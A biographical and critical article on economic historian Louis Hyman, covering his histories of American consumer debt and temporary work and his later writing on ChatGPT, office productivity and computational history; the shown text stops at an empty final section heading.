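# Louis Hyman: A Historian of Debt, Work and Automation

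## Training as a historian and the books on debt, to 2012

Louis Hyman (born 1977) is an American economic historian. He has written two books on personal debt and one on insecure work, and since 2023 he has also written about artificial intelligence. He is the Dorothy Ross Professor of Political Economy in History at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, where he grew up.

Hyman's field is the history of capitalism, a label American historians took up widely in the late 2000s for research on how businesses, finance, labor and law made the economy. Most of these historians trained in history departments and work from archival sources such as company records, trade magazines and congressional hearings. Older labor history started from workers and their unions, strikes and neighborhoods, and mostly left out company leadership. Economists who study the past usually start from a hypothesis and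 a data series and try to measure an effect.

If a family bought a car on credit in 1925, a labor historian might ask whether the monthly payments made an autoworker less willing to strike, and an economist might estimate how much such loans increased car sales. A historian of capitalism asks who designed the loan, which law allowed it, where the lender got the money, and why the lender did not put that money into something else. Hyman asked these questions in nearly everything he published up to 2012. They help show that somebody had to invent a market but, as reviewers of his first book noticed, they are less useful for working out how much each cause contributed.

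### Education and early career

Hyman took a BA in history and mathematics at Columbia University, spent 1999–2000 at the University of Toronto as a Fulbright fellow studying Canadian history, and finished a PhD in American history at Harvard in 2007. His supervisor was Lizabeth Cohen, who had published a history of American consumer society in 2003. In his dissertation, he traced how people who had once owed money to other people came to owe it to institutions.

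His dissertation won a national prize, which the Business History Conference's *Herman E. Krooss Prize for Best Dissertation in Business History* lists under 2008. It also won Harvard's Harold K. Gross Prize for the best dissertation in history, according to Markle's *Louis Hyman*, a profile from a foundation he later advised. A fellowship from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences gave him time to rework the thesis as a book, and he was a lecturer at Harvard when it came out, as Legal History Blog's *Hyman's History of America in Red Ink* (2011) noted that February. *About Louis Hyman*, the biography on his website, describes him as a former associate at the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, which he later wrote about.

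### The argument of *Debtor Nation*

At the start of the twentieth century, personal loans were a business for petty criminals and struggling shopkeepers, but by its end the most profitable banks and corporations in the country were making them. In *Debtor Nation*, Hyman (2011) argues that decisions by companies and governments drove this change by making lending to households more profitable than lending to expand production. He puts little weight on any decline in thrift.

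The story opens with loan sharks, whose rates Delalande (2011), in *Get Yourself Into Debt!*, puts at 60% to 480% a year. From 1917, several states legalized small loans to control them. Few shops had the capital to sell on installments, an arrangement in which the buyer makes a down payment, takes the goods home and owns them only after the last payment. Koehn (2011), in *Nancy Koehn reviews Louis Hyman's "Debtor Nation"*, explains that even Sears, Roebuck and the Singer Sewing Machine company generally lost money on such loans and recovered it through sales volume.

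Mass-producing cars required dealers who could hold stock and customers who could pay, but many of both lacked the cash. Finance companies lent first to the dealers and then to the drivers. General Motors' own lender, GMAC, raised the money by selling bonds to investors who had no dealings with the drivers. By the eve of the Second World War, a quarter of American families were using installment loans for cars and other durable goods.

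On Hyman's account, the Depression furthered this trend because of what the government did about mortgages. Before the 1930s, home loans usually ran for three to five years. The borrower repaid some or all of the principal in that time and asked the bank to renew any remainder. After the crash, lenders pulled their money out, renewals stopped and foreclosures followed. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which Congress created in 1934, offered lenders insurance on a different kind of loan. These loans ran for many years at a regulated rate, and the borrower paid off interest and principal together, a method called amortization. If the borrower defaulted, the insurance fund repaid the lender's principal.

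Two loans of $5,000 show the difference; the figures are illustrative. On an interest-only loan at 6%, the household pays $25 a month (5,000 × 0.06 ÷ 12), and after five years it still owes $5,000. On an amortized loan at 5% over 20 years, or 240 months, the monthly payment is

5,000 × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−240), where r = 0.05 ÷ 12,

which comes to about $33. Of the first payment, $20.83 is interest and $12.17 reduces the debt. After five years the household owes about $4,170, and after twenty it owes nothing. For $8 more a month, the family never faces a day on which it must find $5,000 or a willing banker.

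The second loan also looks different to an outside investor. Suppose an insurance company in Connecticut is considering buying a mortgage from a bank in Iowa. With the old kind, it has to judge the family, the house, and the odds that somebody will refinance the balance in year five. With the FHA kind, the company hardly needs to know anything about Iowa, because the terms are standard, the payments follow a known schedule, and a federal fund insures the principal. The bank can then sell the loan and lend the money again, which makes a national mortgage market possible. Lenders made almost half a billion dollars of FHA-guaranteed mortgages in 1936. By 1939 the total of insured mortgages and home-improvement loans had reached about $4 billion.

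Government guarantees also brought banks into personal lending. Nearly all banks had stayed out of it before the 1930s, with National City Bank the notable exception. In the Depression, firms were scarcely borrowing, banks had idle money, and the government would now guarantee certain loans to individuals. A banker who turned down a guaranteed loan to a homeowner in 1935 may have had no other loan to make. This is the most original part of the book, and Delalande finds Hyman's thesis clearest here. In *The Politics of Consumer Debt*, Hyman (2012) argues that officials facing a glut of idle capital found ways to steer private investment toward public ends, and that later generations have largely forgotten that policymakers have this tool.

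Revolving credit came out of an attempt to restrict borrowing. During the war the government limited installment sales to hold down inflation, and department stores used a gap in the rules to combine the interest charges of an installment loan with the flexibility of the old store account. Customers could pay part of the balance, owe interest on the rest, and keep buying, with no date by which they had to pay off the debt. In the mid-1950s the Boston Store in Fort Dodge, Iowa, calculated that its average revolving-account customer bought 62% more than its average cash customer. The account may not have caused the difference, since people who planned to buy more had more reason to open one. Because jobs were steady and wages were rising, most households could carry the debt, and Hyman grants that many lived better with credit than they could have on cash alone.

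Many people could not get this credit. The typical borrower of the 1950s was a married white man in a suburb. Black city residents often had to buy from neighborhood merchants, who charged more for worse goods, as the sociologist David Caplovitz showed in 1963. Hyman suggests that resentment of those merchants helps explain why rioters targeted their stores in April 1968. Married women had to borrow in their husbands' names, and a widow or divorcée might have no credit record. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex and marital status, and amendments in 1976 added race, religion and age. Lenders turned increasingly to statistical scoring, using data the credit bureaus already had. One bureau held files on more than 27 million people in 1969. Lenders then welcomed the new borrowers and charged them more than usual.

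Hyman also wrote about this episode in *Ending Discrimination, Legitimating Debt*, published in the journal *Enterprise & Society* in March 2011. He begins by observing that Americans felt after 2008 that borrowing had become too easy, yet they had borrowed just as freely in the postwar decades "without the ill consequences". Easy credit alone therefore cannot explain the damage.

His account of the campaigners is less convincing. He presents them as affluent white women whose victory helped poor Black borrowers by accident. But the National Welfare Rights Organization, whose members were mostly poor women and disproportionately Black, was already fighting for store credit in 1968. Lenders routinely discounted or ignored a wife's wages, which hit Black couples hardest because more of them depended on two incomes. The bill Representative Leonor Sullivan of Missouri introduced in 1972 covered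 race, color, religion and national origin as well as sex. Congress passed a narrower law first, then extended it in 1976, as Sullivan had wanted all along.

The last step is the large-scale resale of debt. Mortgage-backed securities appeared in the late 1960s. A firm pools many mortgages and sells investors the right to the payments. Lenders later did the same with credit-card balances. The lender gets its money back at once and can lend again. Because the investor takes on most of the risk of default, the lender has less reason to check whether the borrower can pay. This large-scale resale began just as wages stopped rising for many Americans. Household debt tripled between 1970 and 1979, and the share of households with a credit card rose from one sixth in 1970 to two thirds in 1998.

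By then a customer who struggled to pay could be more profitable than one who paid on time, because of the interest and late charges. In 2006 and again in 2007, the largest card issuers earned more than $18 billion, which Koehn points out was more than Wal-Mart or Microsoft. Hyman attributes this to investors asking the ordinary question, "where can this dollar get the greatest return?", rather than to a conspiracy. Guarantees, revolving interest and resale had made lending to households a very attractive investment. Politicians went along because credit narrowed the gap in living standards without anyone having to raise wages, though it left households with debts.

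### Criticism

*Choice*, a review magazine for academic libraries, named the book one of its top 25 titles of 2011, according to a Simon & Schuster author note. Two historians admired the book but wanted more about borrowers. Delalande regretted that Hyman keeps to institutions and makes little use of sociological research on how working-class people use credit. Koehn, who teaches at Harvard Business School, wanted more on what consumers thought of their debts, and found the statistics sparse and sometimes inconsistent.

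This weakness matters little for the 1930s, where Hyman asks why banks began to lend, and the records of banks and agencies are the right place to look. It matters more after 1970, where he needs to show that families borrowed because their pay had stalled, since a lender's archive is a poor guide to a household's reasons. Good figures on who borrowed, at what income and for what would have helped a great deal, but Koehn found these figures thin.

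Jay Weiser, who teaches law and real estate at Baruch College, is much less favorable in *Credit Is Given*, his review in the Washington Examiner. He says that consumer credit was profitable long before 1900, because shopkeepers hid the charge in the price of the goods. This correction is fair, but it does not refute Hyman's argument, because investors could not buy a shopkeeper's markup. The loan had to become a separate thing with its own price before outside money could flow into it. Weiser calls this "unbundling" the key change of the century, which is close to Hyman's own view. He also disputes Hyman's claim that the card lending of the 1980s created no new investment, arguing that more spending leads manufacturers to build capacity. But he concedes that after 1970 much of the extra spending went to imports.

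Weiser's remaining objection is harder to answer. In Hyman's own account, regulation keeps producing results that nobody intended, as when wartime limits on installment sales led to revolving credit, so it is unclear why the government should be trusted to steer credit better next time. Hyman's best reply is the FHA of the 1930s, but a later FHA program for low-income buyers, Section 235 of the Housing Act of 1968, collapsed in fraud. Hyman blames the realtors, builders and mortgage bankers who cheated first-time buyers, while Weiser blames a design that let people buy with almost no money down. The two explanations are compatible, and neither reflects well on the program.

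### *Borrow*

Hyman's second book, *Borrow: The American Way of Debt* (2012), retells the history for general readers, with more stories and more on the earlier background. In its opening chapter, *When Personal Debt Was Really Business Debt*, he describes John Burrows, a merchant in Davenport, Iowa, who sold goods to farmers on credit and took their wheat and hogs in payment. Burrows prospered for twenty years because few rivals had the capital to wait for a harvest. After the railroad came, new merchants could restock from Chicago in a day, and Burrows closed the business in 1860 and took up farming.

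The chapter also complicates the first book by showing that the resale of mortgages is much older than the New Deal. In the 1880s New York firms were already buying western farm mortgages and issuing bonds against them. Unlike a loan for a refrigerator, the typical farm loan paid for something that could earn the money to repay it, even if some farmers gambled the money away on land and stocks. Three quarters of the farms in the Dakotas carried mortgages, and between 1880 and 1885 the region's wheat crop rose from 3 million to 40 million bushels.

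That distinction lies behind the proposals at the end of *Borrow*. Hyman wanted two new federal agencies, one to assess small and midsized businesses and another to channel money to them by bundling their loans for investors, much as the mortgage market does with home loans. Robert Hertzberg, in strategy+business' *A Credit Report*, thought the plan was easy to criticize and judged Hyman better at chronology than at developing one big idea. But he found "frighteningly right" the book's warning that the crisis had only paused and that the economy's weakness would show once the Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero. The Fed raised them nine times between December 2015 and December 2018, and no second debt crisis followed.

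## Cornell and the history of insecure work, 2011 to 2018

When *Borrow* came out, Hyman was an assistant professor at Cornell's School of Industrial and Labor Relations (ILR School). New York State founded the school in 1945 to study relations between employers and workers and to train people for careers on either side. Hyman's books on debt had ended with families borrowing because their pay had stalled, and at Cornell he began studying what had happened to their jobs.

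### Teaching and directing at Cornell

Hyman became an associate professor, then a full professor, and later held the Neufeld Founders chair, named for one of the school's first two faculty members. He also directed the school's Institute for Workplace Studies in New York City, which supports research and public discussion about work. He probably took over in 2017, when an author note listed him as the incoming director. Columbia University's *Louis Hyman, Ph.D*, a profile written before his next book appeared in 2018, lists him as director. He was still director in January 2023, according to Peoples & Things' *The History of Temp Work* (2023), a podcast episode about that book.

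Hyman put considerable effort into building up his field. He co-founded Cornell's History of Capitalism Initiative, and his website lists him as director of the History of Capitalism Summer Camp, which teaches historians the statistics, accounting and economics that their training mostly leaves out. With Edward Baptist, a Cornell historian of slavery, he taught a free online course on edX and edited *American Capitalism* (2014), a reader with introductions and study questions. He was a founding editor of Columbia University Press's series on the history of U.S. capitalism. With Joseph Tohill, he edited *Shopping for Change* (2017), a collection of essays on what consumers can achieve politically through their purchases. The Gig Economy Data Hub, a website of statistics on freelance and app-based work, includes his profile but does not describe his role.

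### The argument of *Temp*

Viking published *Temp: How American Work, American Business, and the American Dream Became Temporary* in August 2018. Hyman argues that executives and their advisers deliberately dismantled secure employment, starting decades before smartphones existed. He counts many kinds of people as temporary workers, from day laborers and office temps to adjunct professors, management consultants and Uber drivers. In his view, a business can use any of them without promising them anything beyond the task.

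The secure job was itself fairly new. A car or aircraft factory of the 1940s cost so much that its owners needed years of steady production to earn the money back. A strike could ruin that plan, and unions took advantage of this. In 1950, after the great strikes of 1945, General Motors and the United Auto Workers signed a five-year contract known as the "Treaty of Detroit", which gave workers raises tied to the cost of living, health insurance, pensions and a grievance process. In return, the company got a period of calm and predictable labor costs. According to *What Happened to All the Good Jobs?*, a long review of the book in The Nation, Hyman's explanation is essentially that labor was cheaper than idle machines.

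White men got most of these jobs. New Deal labor law largely left out farm and domestic work, where many Black and female workers earned their living, and employers kept women, migrants and people of color out of much of the rest. In an excerpt that accompanies WFAE's *The Origin Story Of The Gig Economy*, Hyman argues that the working lives of those excluded "became the rehearsal for most people's jobs today". In his account, firms learned to rely on insecure labor by employing people the law did not protect, and later applied the same methods to everyone else. Jacobin's *Just How Precarious Is the US Economy?* (2019) acknowledges these exclusions but adds that New Deal unions later gave many of these workers a way to organize, which Hyman leaves out.

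The temp agencies came first. Elmer Winter, a Milwaukee lawyer, needed a secretary to type a Supreme Court brief and found that no employment agency would supply one for so short a job. He and his law partner founded Manpower in 1948 to supply temporary workers. To avoid making permanent staff fear for their jobs, Manpower and its rival Kelly Girl sent women in white gloves and presented them as wives earning a little extra money, who would fill in during a vacation and then leave. In 1961 Winter wrote a book for such women, recommending work as a cure for "housewifitis".

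Manpower's own surveys did not support this view. The temps earned not much less than their husbands, so many households must have depended on the money. 9to5, an organization of working women, surveyed temps in the 1970s and got similar answers. Winter had much larger plans. The Kirkus review of *Temp* highlights a speech in which he warned executives during the 1958 recession that labor costs and foreign competition would soon end lifetime employment.

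Few large firms acted on this until their own model failed. In the 1960s American corporations bought companies in unrelated industries, and by Hyman's count about 90% of the Fortune 500 were doing so by the end of the decade. James Ling, a Dallas electrician, built the country's 25th-largest corporation in roughly ten years by borrowing against the companies he bought. These conglomerates turned out to be no more profitable than other firms, and the boom collapsed around 1969. Executives had lost confidence in size and planning, and paid consultants to tell them what to do instead.

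Hyman, who had worked at McKinsey, thinks its consultants recommended a kind of company that resembled their own. McKinsey told associates who weren't promoted within a few years to leave, and in the 1960s only 17% of those it hired after business school became partners. Those who left usually found well-paid work quickly, so it was easy for consultants to believe that insecurity kept an organization sharp. They advised clients to keep a small core of permanent staff and bring in everyone else as needed. Kelly was soon selling the same idea as "core and ring". Hewlett-Packard, once committed to job security, set up an internal pool of temps called Flex Force. By 1988, 90% of American businesses used temps, though that figure includes any firm that hired one temp for a week.

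The explanation is plausible, but it makes the consultants' influence hard to separate from the pressure on their clients. A firm losing sales in 1975 might have cut its staff without McKinsey's advice. Hyman notes that hiring consultants let executives blame someone else if a plan went wrong, which suggests that some had already decided what to do. Union weakness also played a direct part. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics review of *The Temp Economy*, an earlier history by the sociologist Erin Hatton, most agencies had refused to send temps to break strikes until the mid-1980s, when employers began to treat the practice as acceptable.

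### Electronics and the missing robots

The chapters on electronics matter most for Hyman's later writing on automation. In an essay excerpted in Bunk's *The Undocumented Workers who Built Silicon Valley*, Hyman wrote that Detroit's car plants had more robots than Silicon Valley, even though Apple boasted in 1984 of a highly automated Macintosh factory. At the audio manufacturer Ampex, women, most of them women of color, grew their fingernails long because nails worked better than tongs for placing components on a circuit board. Subcontracted workers dipped metal parts in vats of boiling chemicals, in huts ventilated only by open doors and a few slow fans. Home workers ranked below them. Investigators found that between 10% and 30% of electronics firms sent work out to people's homes, where a mother and her children might assemble parts at the kitchen table for seven cents apiece.

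Ampex's products changed before a machine could pay for itself, so the company did not automate. If a machine costs $300,000 and saves 60 cents in labor on each board (the figures are illustrative), the firm breaks even after 500,000 boards. If it redesigns the product after 100,000, it has saved $60,000 and lost $240,000. When a subcontractor finds people who will do the work for less, so that the machine saves only 20 cents a board, the break-even point rises to 1.5 million. Cheap, disposable labor therefore filled in until the robots came and also made them a worse investment.

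In a passage of the book that Greg Epstein quotes in an interview on RICentral, Hyman advises readers of the electronics industry's history to "simply picture a woman of color" whenever someone says "robot". This advice fits the 1970s and 1980s better than electronics in general, since a longer production run or a more adaptable machine would change the calculation of whether to use workers or machines.

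### Uber and what Hyman proposed

Hyman argues that millions of people already had jobs with low pay and unpredictable hours when Uber appeared, and that driving was a way to fill the gaps. In WhoWhatWhy's *Temp Work* (2018), an interview from the week of publication, he calls Uber "the waste product of the service economy" and says anyone who wants to understand it should look at Starbucks and Walmart.

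Hyman also connects insecure work with debt. He says that a little over half of American families see their income swing by about 30% from month to month, and that a family with no savings covers a bad month with a credit card. He cites JPMorgan Chase research that found people with access to gig work borrowed less. Driving for Uber is a poor substitute for a steady wage, but it may be a better way to get through a bad month than credit card debt.

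Hyman does not want to bring back the postwar job. He says even the men who had it gave up their independence for security and spent their days on tedious or exhausting work. He would separate health care and retirement benefits from employment so that people could work for themselves without losing either, and he is open to a basic income. He also suggests changes to labor law, more help for small businesses, and worker-owned platforms. He thinks coal miners, for example, should learn to sell the skills they already have on sites such as Upwork and Etsy before anyone retrains them to handle data, though Kirkus's reviewer wondered whether Etsy was recruiting coal miners.

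Hyman's optimism comes partly from the history of emancipation. He told WhoWhatWhy that slavery accounted for a little over half of American GDP in 1850, and that an economy able to survive emancipation could survive almost any reform. That figure is much too high, because estimates of that size count the same cotton repeatedly, as a crop, as trade and as cloth. The crop itself was worth around a twentieth of national output. Emancipation still shows that a legal change can reorganize an economy, but it is weaker evidence that an economy will absorb any such change easily.

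### The essay of August 2018

Three days before the book came out, Hyman explained its theory of technology in *It's Not Technology That's Disrupting Our Jobs* (2018), in The New York Times. He argues that employers and lawmakers first reorganize work, and then somebody builds technology that exploits the new arrangement and speeds it up. People usually assume that the new machine comes first and work changes to suit it.

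His main example is English textiles, although he names no country. Families once spun and wove at home, working for themselves. In the eighteenth century manufacturers gathered workers under one roof, divided the tasks among them, supervised them and paid them a wage. Hyman calls this the "industrious revolution" and says it had to come before the factory machinery of the nineteenth century, because a power loom was no use to scattered farmers. He thinks the decades since the 1970s have been a second industrious revolution, with apps as the counterpart of the power loom.

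Temp work gives him a better test. In 1950 a company could get a temp by telephone, almost as easily as with an app. By the end of the 1950s, Winter was offering to replace entire workforces and could show that this would save money. Nearly all the Fortune 500 used Manpower, but few accepted the offer. The technique and the savings were available for more than ten years before most firms wanted them. Hyman attributes the delay to a sense of obligation between employers and employees that lasted until the 1970s, when executives began to care more about share prices and short-term gains.

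This is good evidence that an available technology is not enough to change how people work, but it does not establish that organization generally comes first. The textile case is also weaker than Hyman allows. Economic historians mostly use "industrious revolution" differently, to mean households working longer hours so that they could buy more goods. Richard Arkwright's spinning mill at Cromford, which opened in 1771, brought workers together around water-powered machines, so the machinery and the factory arrived at the same time. Hyman's own account of electronics also gives technology a larger part, since fast-changing products were the reason Ampex wanted workers it could easily drop.

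He put it more carefully in the WhoWhatWhy interview, saying that technology creates possibilities but does not determine which of them people take. He applied this to artificial intelligence, expecting software that recognizes patterns to raise productivity a great deal and leave less work to do. He thought business and politics would decide what became of the people it displaced, and added that in the past there had always been something else for them to do. Only precedent supports that last point, since his theory does not guarantee that other work will be available.

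### Reviews

The book won the William G. Bowen Prize, and Penguin Random House says critics at the New York Times named it among the year's triumphs. The Times review, which the Star Tribune's *Business Bookshelf* (2018) printed in shortened form, describes Manpower and McKinsey as two sides of a vise, one supplying the labor and the other the ideology. The Nation's reviewer found the history persuasive and richly detailed. Erica Groshen, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, praised the book in a blurb.

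Almost every reviewer had doubts about the book's ending. The Times called it "weirdly upbeat", and Truthdig's *The Permanent Temp Economy* referred to "brief hopeful nostrums". According to Publishers Weekly's *Temp* (2018), Hyman left it very uncertain whether workers would end up freer or just less secure. The historian Nancy MacLean recommended the book in a blurb but compared its optimistic ending to whistling in a graveyard.

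The most serious complaint is that Hyman says too little about how workers could gain power. He shows that autoworkers won security by occupying factories, and he says in interviews that workers will have to organize again. But The Nation's reviewer points out that he sees little use for existing unions and barely discusses what would replace them. Most of the resistance he describes ends in defeat. Programmers whom Microsoft had wrongly classed as contractors sued and won $97 million, less than half a percent of the company's annual revenue, and Hyman judges that Microsoft got a bargain. If skilled programmers with a good legal case won so little, a drivers' cooperative competing with Uber needs a more detailed plan than he gives.

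### How many people work this way?

Both the book's publicity and the August essay relied on an estimate by the economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger that 94% of net new jobs over about ten years had been outside traditional employment. In 2016 they estimated that between 15.8% and 17.2% of workers were in "alternative arrangements", as independent contractors, on-call workers, agency temps or workers whom contract firms supply to clients. The government's survey had put the share at 10.7% in 2005.

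A figure like 94% is very sensitive to small errors in the measured share of workers in alternative work. If, in round numbers, the workforce grows from 140 million to 149 million and that share rises from 10.7% to 15.8%, the number of such workers grows from about 15 million to 23.5 million. The increase of 8.5 million is roughly 95% of the 9 million new jobs. If the share rises by only one percentage point, the figure is 27%, and if the share does not rise at all, it is 11%.

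The share had barely moved. In June 2018 the Bureau of Labor Statistics released its first survey of such work in twelve years. Fortune (2018) reported that independent contractors fell from 7.4% of workers in 2005 to 6.9% in 2017, and that all alternative arrangements together made up 10.1%. The journalist Doug Henwood argued that Katz and Krueger's sample had been small and unrepresentative. The two economists then revised their estimate down to a modest increase at most, which Jacobin's reviewer summarizes as essentially no change. It would have been hard to add the June figures to a book already at the printer, but Hyman's essay appeared ten weeks after their release and still cited the 94% figure.

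Later figures are similar. In July 2023, 7.4% of workers were independent contractors, 1.7% were on call, 0.6% worked for temp agencies and 0.5% worked for contract firms, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Summary* (2024). The other 89.9% had traditional arrangements. The Bureau separately counts "contingent" workers, who do not expect their jobs to last. They made up 4.9% of the workforce in 1995 and 3.8% in 2017, according to the Bureau's *3.8 percent of workers were contingent in May 2017*. Their share was 4.3% in 2023.

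These shares cover only a person's main job, so they miss somebody who drives for Uber after a shift at Walmart, the case Hyman describes. The Bureau also counted second jobs in 2023 and found 1.9 million people working as independent contractors in them, a little over 1% of everyone employed. It ran the survey again in May 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proposed Revision of Information Collection* (2026) set out new questions for July 2026 about app work over the previous four weeks, which should catch more short and irregular jobs.

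Yosif (2026), who works for the staffing industry's trade association, sees a turning point for the industry. In *American Staffing Association chief economist*, Yosif reports that temporary help added the second-most jobs of more than 300 industries in 2026, and argues that the future of work is temporary. This growth follows a long slump, and StaffingHub reports that agencies had 2.49 million jobs in May 2026, slightly fewer than a year earlier.

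Hyman's history does not depend on the 94% figure. He places the decisive changes in the 1970s and 1980s, and the Bureau's survey began only in 1995, so a flat trend since then is compatible with a large earlier shift. The flat trend does count against his statements that all the new jobs are in the flexible economy.

Hyman also replies that firms "don't need to replace everybody to make the rest insecure". A permanent employee who knows that a temp could take over next week may accept less pay and complain less. This is plausible, but a count of temps cannot test it. Testing it would take evidence on whether permanent staff lose their jobs more often where temps are common. Without that evidence, Hyman could treat either a rise in temp work or no change as support for his argument.

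His policy advice depends more on the numbers. He urges Americans to stop trying to prop up job-based security. Jacobin's reviewer objects that this is a needless concession if most people still have ordinary employers whom the law can hold to their duties. That objection is strong, because nine in ten workers are in traditional arrangements. The case for portable benefits holds up much better. In 2023, 80.3% of independent contractors preferred to work that way, so pushing them all into standard jobs would go against most of their wishes. Only 16.6% of agency temps had health insurance through their employer, compared with 54.4% of workers in traditional arrangements.

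## Using AI as a historian: the 2023 essay, Johns Hopkins and computational history

Hyman was unimpressed when he first tried ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released in November 2022. He asked it what caused the First World War and got a list of contributing factors in mediocre prose. A class he taught at Cornell on quantitative methods in history changed his mind. His students wrote Python programs to look for change over time in historical data. The coding was easy enough but slow, and it left them less time for the larger historical questions. In *How ChatGPT can help make us human again* (2023), a New York Times newsletter, he reports that ChatGPT wrote this code so well that weeks of class work now took a day or two.

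That fall he required every student in a Cornell class to use ChatGPT. According to his conference abstract *Teaching AI and History*, the class combined standard econometrics with readings on how historians should handle data critically. Students who had never written a program analyzed sources ranging from the 1850 census to a 1950 survey of consumer finances. Jo Guldi, a historian at Emory University, described a business history course of his in a 2024 interview for the American Historical Review's podcast. His students turned scanned punch cards from the early twentieth-century labor movement into a data set, apparently of union membership, then analyzed it statistically. Hyman had told her that the work would once have taken three semesters and now took one. That is his own estimate of speed, and it doesn't show how much the students learned.

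### The essay of April 2023

Hyman explained what this could mean for other office workers in *It's Not the End of Work. It's the End of Boring Work*, which The New York Times published on April 22, 2023. He begins with the productivity paradox, the economist Robert Solow's 1987 observation that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Businesses had been buying computers for a decade, yet productivity growth had slowed.

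Part of Hyman's explanation is that software often wastes time. People spend half an hour on a PDF form they could have filled out in a minute with a pencil, or an hour exchanging emails to settle something that needed 30 seconds on the phone. But he puts more weight on how firms organize work, as he had in his August 2018 essay. Conveyor belts already existed when Henry Ford installed them. Ford's breakthrough was to divide the building of a car into small repetitive tasks and arrange the workers around the belt. Offices never made a comparable change, and in Hyman's view they still use computers as typewriters and calculators.

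He thought ChatGPT could change this because it writes code. Most office jobs consist largely of moving data around, and a short program can do much of that. Clerks who once had to ask the I.T. department for such a program could now describe the task to ChatGPT in ordinary English and get the code. Hyman calls this "everyday automation". At a medical supply company, for example, a program could track orders and deliveries in a spreadsheet while the clerk worked out why a batch of medicine had gone missing.

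Hyman knew that this would frighten people. An employee who spends five hours on a report that a program can produce in five seconds may wonder why the company still needs them. He said that successful companies would give such people harder problems, but conceded that some shortsighted ones would just cut staff. He also admitted that reorganizing a company is much harder than upgrading its software, and that real change "might take a generation or two".

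The essay overstates the productivity paradox. Hyman writes that trillions of dollars of computer technology have done "almost nothing" for productivity, but productivity growth picked up in the 1990s. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that the benefits appeared in industries where firms had reorganized production to use the new technology, which supports Hyman's explanation of the paradox.

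His claim that work nobody can automate will be better paid "almost by definition" is weaker. The electronics assembly work he described in *Temp* was not worth automating, but it was badly paid. Pay also depends on how many people can do the job and whether workers can bargain.

### Does AI make office workers more productive?

In 2023 Hyman relied on a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers gave 444 college-educated professionals a writing task, such as drafting a news release or a delicate email, and let half of them use ChatGPT. That half took less time, wrote better and enjoyed the task more. The tool also helped weaker writers do the job well. The study was useful early evidence, but it covered a single task that suited the tool and did not test coding, where Hyman expected larger gains.

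In a later trial, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms through their ordinary work between September 2023 and October 2024 (*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, 2025). Half of the workers, chosen at random, got Copilot, an assistant that Microsoft had built into its email, meeting and document software. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft.

Over six months, workers with access to Copilot spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those without it. The estimated saving for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks was 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of the time a typical worker had spent on email. The researchers calculated the 3.6 hours by dividing the average saving by the share of workers who became regular users because they were offered access, which must have been about 36% (1.3 ÷ 3.6). This method assumes that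 occasional users saved no time, so the estimate is too high if they saved some.

Regular users also seem to have finished documents between 5% and 25% faster, but time spent in meetings did not change. Workers can change how they answer email on their own, but they need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. This fits Hyman's view that organization is the obstacle, and so does the variation between firms. Workers with access used Copilot in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. But the trial could not show what a reorganized office would achieve, because the typical participant had only one close coworker with the tool.

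There was little sign of the move to harder problems that Hyman had hoped for. Regular users gained about four hours a week of uninterrupted time but did not write significantly more documents. The researchers conclude that these workers did not take on new responsibilities. However, the researchers could not see the content of anyone's work, so they could have missed a change from easy documents to difficult ones.

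Danish workers in eleven occupations reported smaller time savings in 2024, averaging about 2.8% of their hours, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025). That is a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Dillon and colleagues note that the Danish research found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. The economist Anders Humlum, one of its two authors, told Fortune (2025) that some employees did not know whether they could use AI at work. Without encouragement, he said, they had little room to tell a manager they could now take on more.

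Company executives had noticed only modest gains by early 2026. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, reported by People Matters, 89% said AI had not measurably affected labor productivity over the previous three years. In the American survey by Baslandze and colleagues, nearly 750 financial executives put the average gain from AI in 2025 at 1.8%. But the researchers calculated a gain of only about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and 0.4% elsewhere, from the changes in revenue and staffing that these executives attributed to AI. If employees finish their work sooner but the firm sells no more and employs the same number of people, revenue per worker stays the same. The researchers think much of the revenue will come later, and executives expected the calculated gains to roughly double in 2026.

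National figures look better. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that US productivity rose 2.7% in 2025. The analyst who made the estimate attributed the rise to businesses starting to benefit from their investment in AI. Fortune also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis finding of 1.9% extra cumulative growth since ChatGPT's release. It is hard to know how much of this growth AI caused, since many other things affect national productivity.

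Hyman was right that AI could speed up routine office tasks and that firms would be slow to benefit. His larger claim, that reorganizing the office would bring a surge in productivity, still needs a direct test. A study could give two groups of offices the same tools and redesign the jobs in only one group. The tools would have to be current, because the software in the Microsoft trial was far less capable than what offices can use now.

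### Johns Hopkins

Hyman signed the Times essay as a Cornell historian and was still teaching there in the fall of 2023. He probably moved to Johns Hopkins around the beginning of 2024, since his abstract about the fall 2023 class lists it as his university and Guldi placed him there in the summer of 2024.

At Johns Hopkins, Hyman holds the Dorothy Ross chair and works at the SNF Agora Institute, which studies democracy and civic life. *About Louis Hyman* also lists him as a member of the university's Data Science and AI Institute and as director of the Center for Economy and Society, a division of the Agora Institute. *Research Director*, a Johns Hopkins job advertisement, describes the center's purpose as reviving debate about politics, economics and culture.

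His recent work on method belongs to computational history, which uses code and language models to read and count sources. He writes for Computational History, a newsletter in which historians explain their techniques to each other. In April 2026 he published four posts there, including one on why he trusts students to make the right choice about AI. He was the contact for a conference on AI and history that Johns Hopkins scheduled for October 15 and 16, 2026. All the in-person places were taken by the end of August, according to UMBC's *AI and History Conference*.

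The American Historical Association, the main professional body for historians in the United States, made this one of its official conferences. Two years earlier, the *AI Handout* (2024) on its website had been much more hostile. It called AI based on language models "context free, data appropriating, hallucination spawning, and risky", though it accepted that some AI with limited data and open methods had been useful.

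### Reading a 900-page probate

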